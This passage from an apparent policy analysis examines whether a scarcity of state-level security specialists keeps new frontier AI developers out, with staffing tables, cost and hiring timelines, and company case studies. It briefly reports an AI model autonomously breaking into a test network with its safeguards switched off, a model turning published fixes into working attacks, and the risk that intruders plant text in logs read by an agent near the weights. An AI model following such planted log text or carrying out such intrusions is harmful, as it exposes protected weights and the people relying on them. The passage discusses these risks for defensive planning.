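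Open-weight models are also a useful reserve, because nobody can withdraw a model that the entrant has already downloaded. When a US order led Anthropic to suspend two models in June, companies that used them to check code lost them too. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode, made this point in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026).

### Attackers have the same tools

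The successful runs against the British institute's network suggest that AI could help attackers as well as defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took just over five hours and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was responding, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. A well-defended company would be harder to break into, but at that price an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

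Attackers can do some of their work without a restricted model. Epoch AI reports that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per release. Even an OC2 attacker on RAND's scale, a single professional with a budget of $10,000, could afford about ten such attacks.

This probably strengthens criminals more than leading intelligence services, which already had people able to do such work. But a service that needs fewer hackers for each operation can run more of them, which makes a new developer more likely to be a target. More break-ins by criminals would also make a state's break-in harder to identify. Three security organisations wrote in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch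 them.

Patching faster only partly solves the problem. Cloudflare knows of teams that aim to install patches within two hours of a flaw being published. If testing a patch takes a day, they can meet that target only by skipping the tests. Cloudflare recommends designing systems so that a flaw in one part does not give an attacker access to the rest.

### Keeping people and software away from the weights

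The entrant can reduce its security work by having less to defend. It could give 15 people access to the weights instead of 300, and the machines that hold the weights could run only the programs needed to load the model and answer requests. Email, web browsers and most research tools would stay on other machines.

Suppose an incumbent has ten million lines of code on the systems that can reach its weights, and an entrant has 200,000. If an AI review reports one possible flaw per 2,000 lines, and an engineer needs half a day to check each, the incumbent has 5,000 findings to check, which would take one engineer about 11 years. The entrant has 100, which would take 50 days. These figures are invented, but leaving out software saves work however good the AI is.

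Better hardware could further reduce the need for specialists. Confidential computing uses protected areas of a chip to shield weights and code, even while the chip is processing them. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth in importance among AI security measures. They ranked a sealed hardware module for the weights eighth, and mathematical proof that a system cannot do certain things, such as send its weights out, ninth. The module still has to be designed, so an entrant cannot plan on buying one.

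An incumbent can build a simple system too, but it has to move running products onto it and change the habits of thousands of employees, while an entrant has no existing products or habits to change. But the entrant's minimal design suits storing and running a finished model better than training one, because training a frontier model spreads the weights across thousands of chips and needs a lot of complicated software. Researchers will also lose time whenever they need something from the protected machines.

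### The 100 posts recalculated

Suppose 60 of the entrant's 90 general posts cover software and monitoring, and the other 30 cover hardware, buildings and staff. Modest automation saves a quarter of the work in software and monitoring and nothing elsewhere. Strong automation saves 70 per cent of that work, 10 per cent of the work on hardware, buildings and staff, and 20 per cent of the specialists' work. In the last column, attackers' use of AI also increases the work left for specialists and for software and monitoring staff by half.

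| Posts | No AI | Modest | Strong | Strong, more attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and monitoring | 60 | 45 | 18 | 27 |
| Hardware, buildings and staff | 30 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| State-level specialists | 10 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Checking and guarding the AI tools | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **88** | **58** | **71** |

The new posts are necessary because intruders can get in through the AI tools themselves. Meserole warns against giving a single agent private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that reads logs near the weights already has the first two, because an intruder can write into the logs. Someone must therefore make sure that it never gets a way to communicate with the outside.

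The total number of posts depends mostly on how much software and monitoring work AI saves, and every ten percentage points saved removes six posts. The number of specialists depends more on the attackers. If their use of AI increases the specialists' work by more than a quarter, the entrant needs more than ten specialists even with strong automation. The saving of two specialists is doubtful anyway, because ten people already cover the different fields thinly, and spending less time on paperwork does not give a counterintelligence officer expertise in chips.

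A team of 58 would also fall short of RAND's 2024 benchmark of about 100. It might protect the weights just as well, but a customer or government that uses the benchmark could refuse to accept a team that small.

A simpler design matters most if AI saves little work. If the design removes a third of the software and monitoring work before automation, the total falls from 88 to 73 in the modest case, but only from 58 to 52 in the strong one. The entrant has to choose the design in its first months, before it can know how much work AI will save.

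## Testing whether the shortage keeps new developers out

A shortage of specialists could keep a new developer out by making them too expensive to hire, or by delaying the developer until its money runs out. If either has happened, some evidence should appear among the companies that have entered since 2023. But a company needs these specialists only if it wants protection against states or someone else insists on it, so the result also depends on the security standard actually in force.

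### The team's cost beside the cost of computing

A team of 100 costs $50 million to $150 million a year if each person costs the company $0.5 million to $1.5 million in salary, shares, taxes and equipment. The $0.5 million figure is slightly above OpenAI's highest advertised salary for infrastructure security, and the $1.5 million figure allows for a generous grant of shares.

Developers rarely publish what their current models cost to train. For a rough comparison, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed regulating companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The team would cost 5 to 15 per cent of that $1 billion. The leading developers probably spend several times the threshold, and at $5 billion a year the team's share would fall to between 1 and 3 per cent.

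The table compares the team's cost over two years with the money several companies have raised. Former leaders of OpenAI founded the first two companies. The figures for those two date from 2024 and 2025 and may now be too low. Anthropic's figure covers only its stock-market listing in November, the largest on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

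| Company | Money raised | Share needed for two years of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | 5–15% |
| Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion | 3–10% |
| Prometheus | $12 billion | 0.8–2.5% |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | 0.1–0.4% |

The cost is a burden for the first two companies, but it would not stop either. An entrant with $500 million would need 20 to 60 per cent of its money for the team, but it could not afford the computers for a frontier model anyway. Paying the ten specialists a premium would barely change these shares.

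Staff are only part of the cost of security. Jeffrey Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. For a company that spends $3 billion a year, that is $1 billion, or nearly seven times the cost of the most expensive version of the team. IFP expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars and wants the government to own them. These costs could well keep a new developer out even if specialists were plentiful.

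### Which part of the project finishes last

Time is a bigger problem than money for the 200-person entrant that wants to reach SL4 within 24 months. The quick case below assumes that it hires one specialist every six weeks and five general staff a month. The slow case assumes one specialist every three months and three general staff a month. The times for private vetting and for computers are also assumptions. The clearance times assume that finding a sponsor takes three months or a year.

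| Task | Month finished, quick case | Month finished, slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips in an existing data centre | 4 | 12 |
| Vet the first 15 custodians of the weights privately | 6 | 9 |
| Hire the first four specialists | 6 | 12 |
| Hire all ten specialists | 15 | 30 |
| Fill the 90 general posts | 18 | 30 |
| Get uncleared engineers through government clearance | 19 | 28 |
| Build a data centre with a new grid connection | 24 | 60 |
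| Hire four specialists and train the rest | 30 | 36 |

If the entrant builds its own data centre and hires all its specialists, the data centre is the last task to be completed. A power connection can take even longer than the slow case allows. In 2024 the utility Dominion Energy warned that large data centres in northern Virginia might wait up to seven years for one. If the entrant rents its computers instead, the last task is government clearance in the quick case, which ends in month 19, and hiring in the slow case, which ends in month 30.

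An entrant that relies on training would miss the 24-month deadline even in the quick case, because the first four teachers arrive only in month 6 and their trainees need two years. An entrant with enough money could instead buy a small security firm, much as Google bought Mandiant, a far larger one. That might bring in several specialists at once, though some would probably leave after the sale.

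A new developer can have its computers in place before it has a model worth stealing. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months, using gas turbines for part of the power. It had started work in March 2023 but did not release Grok 3, its first model to rival the leaders on many tests, until February 2025. A new developer on that 23-month timetable would finish hiring its security team five months before releasing its first frontier model in the quick case, and seven months after in the slow case.

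Waiting those seven months could cost more than the team. Renting computers at $50 million a month would cost $350 million over that period, compared with at most $300 million for two years of the team's pay. The loss would be lower than $350 million because the entrant could use the computers for smaller experiments in the meantime. It could also train the model on time and accept weaker protection for seven months. Most companies would probably do this if nothing prevented them.

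An incumbent can find general staff much faster by moving its own engineers. In a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. By early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An entrant with 200 staff that moved as many would have 50 people left to build its model. Moving engineers helps fill the 90 general posts rather than the ten specialist ones, since few product engineers have defended a company against a foreign intelligence service.

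Security work can delay established developers too. In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. It also moved more than 100 technical staff away from model development (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay was also meant to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend), so it is weak evidence of a staff shortage. But a company with products on sale and $81 billion from investors can afford a six-week delay much more easily than one relying on its first funding round.

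### The companies that entered or tried

xAI is the clearest case of successful entry. By May 2026 the US government had signed an agreement to test its models, alongside those of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Little is public about its security staff. Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. That remark concerned safety rather than security, so it does not reveal whether xAI employs state-level specialists. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. Whatever the truth of the allegation, it did not stop the company from developing models.

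DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, avoided much of the problem by publishing its weights, so nobody needs to steal them. Its research methods and unreleased models still need protection. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, containing users' chats and secret keys. An ordinary security engineer could have prevented this basic mistake, and it did little to slow the company. Later that year, the press reported that some employees had to hand in their passports, which suggests that a developer in China may have ways of controlling staff that an American company lacks. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, as uncomfortably close to the American frontier.

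Safe Superintelligence seems to have taken secrecy seriously from the start. Its founding statement in 2024 said its business model would shield safety and security from short-term commercial pressure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that job candidates had to leave their phones in a container that blocks radio signals. The company opened an office in Tel Aviv, where it could recruit former members of Unit 8200, but it has not said whether its security staff work there.

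There is even less evidence about Thinking Machines Lab, whose first product, released in 2025, helped customers adapt existing open-weight models. Prometheus appears to have hired Google DeepMind's former security chief, Vijay Bolina, but the size of its security team is not public.

None of the five has publicly blamed a delay on a lack of security specialists. This is weak evidence that the shortage did no harm, because companies have good reasons not to disclose gaps in their defences. A founder who abandoned a plan after failing to recruit a security chief might never have announced it, and so would be missing from any list of entrants. All five also had rich backers or famous founders, which made recruitment easier for them than for most newcomers.

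Five cases would be weak evidence even if the companies were a random sample and had published everything. If the shortage seriously delayed 30 per cent of entrants, there would still be about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 to the fifth power) that none of the five was seriously delayed. If it delayed 45 per cent, that chance would be about 5 per cent.

These companies also didn't have to prove that they could stop a foreign intelligence service before starting work. Their success suggests that ordinary security was enough to enter the market, but not that they could have staffed an SL4 team.

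### Where incumbents stand

In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later Lisa Thiergart, co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated in the talk *Security* (2025) that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4, while some were much further behind. Both knew people inside the companies, but their estimates were informal and neither ranked the developers by name.

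Later company statements are consistent with those estimates, but nearly all the detailed ones come from Anthropic, whose AI Safety Levels (ASL) differ from RAND's scale. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls and says that 5.2 per cent of employees worked in security or related jobs. That is close to RAND's 5 per cent rule for SL3, although "related jobs" may include people whom RAND would not count. The protections are not designed to stop state attackers who specifically target the company. They are also not designed to stop insiders who can obtain access to the weights, so they appear to fall short of SL3, which should stop insiders.

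Anthropic wrote in its February *Risk Report* (2026) that defending against such insiders and states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". By August it was saying that no frontier developer met that standard, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The claim agrees with the outside estimates, and it is more believable because Anthropic is admitting its own weakness, although the company cannot know every competitor's defences and has some interest in saying that nobody does better.

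Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a July 2027 target for most of a long list of security improvements. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had done little work on the physical security that should go with them. The leading companies are therefore moving towards SL4, and a new developer that planned only for today's standard could be behind by the time it had a model.

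For now, though, the entrant can match the incumbents' security with something close to SL3. RAND's minimum for that level is 24 security staff, including one state-level specialist. At the same rate per person, this team would cost $12 million to $36 million a year. The entrant could probably hire it in months, and would be no worse protected than the incumbents if it were outbid for nine more specialists.

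### Whether anyone requires protection against states

US federal policy does not yet require AI companies to be able to defend themselves against foreign intelligence services. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models and giving the government early access to them. The order could become a basis for stronger oversight, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The White House decided to share the framework's details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A new developer that has not joined therefore cannot tell whether established developers have agreed to a particular security standard.

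In September six large companies signed another accord with the White House, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it too is voluntary. xAI signed it, and the government was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

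Some laws address security without setting a required level. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but does not specify which attackers they must be able to stop. The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for companies to name the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. A regulator could decide that adequate protection for a very powerful model must cover attacks by states, but neither law explicitly requires this.

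Contracts for classified work can be stricter. Anthropic's February report lists a version of Claude for national security agencies that runs on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, where every user needs at least a secret clearance. Because Amazon operates those clouds, a new developer could presumably rent much of the same protection. The copy of its model in the government cloud might then be far better protected than the original weights in the developer's own data centre.

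Company policies have required less security than RAND's higher levels. IFP found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for comparable dangers. Both companies may have strengthened their policies since. Still, RAND's higher levels do not keep new developers out while nobody meets or enforces them.

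### The dispute over stricter rules

Critics of the large AI developers expect regulation to protect those companies from competition. Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the call by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow frontier development "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". That criticism concerns the pace of AI development, but it is easily extended to security staffing. Incumbents help to write the standards, already employ many of the specialists, and could persuade lawmakers to give existing models extra time to comply. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company bends the rules to its own advantage.

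Anthropic's proposed law is milder than this criticism suggests. It would exempt a company that spent $900 million a year on AI research and had little revenue. Companies above the thresholds would need a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise", but the law would not set a minimum number of specialists. However, a well-funded entrant would pass the $1 billion spending threshold before it sold anything. It would then have to pay for compliance without an incumbent's income.

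Amodei (2026) has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of development. Ortutay reports that he also wants to block the training or deployment of models above certain capabilities unless safety and security improve to match. Such a rule could stop an entrant with a strong model and a weak security team, but it could equally stop an incumbent. If it required SL4 immediately, on present evidence it would stop every incumbent.

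Given the sums above, a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of chips can pay 100 security staff, and a rule that costs it 3 per cent of its budget is unlikely to decide whether it enters. The time needed to hire those staff is more likely to be an obstacle, because offering higher pay does not quickly increase the number of people who have tracked a foreign intelligence service.

Others accept having fewer developers for the sake of security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that start-ups could not protect the most important AI secrets from China, and predicted that the US would bring the work into a government-led project. Part of the reasoning is that more developers mean more chances of theft. If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 23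 per cent with five developers and 40 per cent with ten. A newcomer with weak defences would raise that chance more than an established company would.

But excluding newcomers would also make each remaining developer a more valuable target. A foreign service that had divided its hackers among ten companies could concentrate them on five, and the 5 per cent would no longer hold. Excluding American newcomers would also not stop Chinese companies from publishing strong models. The case for fewer developers is therefore strongest if the remaining developers' models are far ahead of any that anyone can download, and if those developers become much harder to steal from.

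IFP and Ladish make a related argument that does not require fewer developers. Both say that if only one company spends heavily on security, it falls behind its competitors, so every company has a reason to spend too little. A rule that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage. It could also help an entrant that had designed for SL4 from the start, since its older competitors would have to rebuild systems already in use.

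Rewards could have a similar effect to rules. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a certain security level. If incumbents reached that level two years before an entrant that lacked enough specialists, the entrant would pay more for electricity than they did during those two years. That extra cost would be a barrier even in Stigler's narrow sense.

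### When the shortage would bind

The shortage would matter most if a law or an indispensable customer required SL4 before a company trained or released its first frontier model. A deadline two years after release would give the entrant time to recruit specialists and perhaps some revenue to pay them. The requirement would put entrants at a greater disadvantage if incumbents could keep selling their existing models while working to meet it, because only entrants would have nothing to sell in the meantime.

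The effect of the shortage would also depend on how the rule measured security. An entrant would find the shortage hard to avoid if the rule required ten employees with hands-on experience of state operations. If the rule instead required it to withstand a realistic test attack, the entrant could, for example, use a simpler system, automate more or share a secure data centre with other companies. It would still need specialists to design its defences, but it might manage with six good ones instead of ten.

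Whether the shortage keeps entrants out also depends on the supply of specialists. In the low estimate, only 90 people with current skills are willing to work for an AI company. If five incumbents employed 18 each, an entrant could hire only by persuading people to leave them. In the middle estimate of 800, each incumbent would have to employ 160 to leave none available, which seems unlikely. Exclusion is more likely in a narrow field such as chip tampering, where there may be only seven suitable candidates even in the middle estimate.

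Finally, the shortage would delay an entrant only if the entrant were otherwise ready. A company still waiting for a grid connection in month 40 loses no time if its last specialist arrives in month 30. A company that had rented its chips, finished its model in month 23 and lacked only security specialists would lose seven months, if somebody had the power to make it wait.
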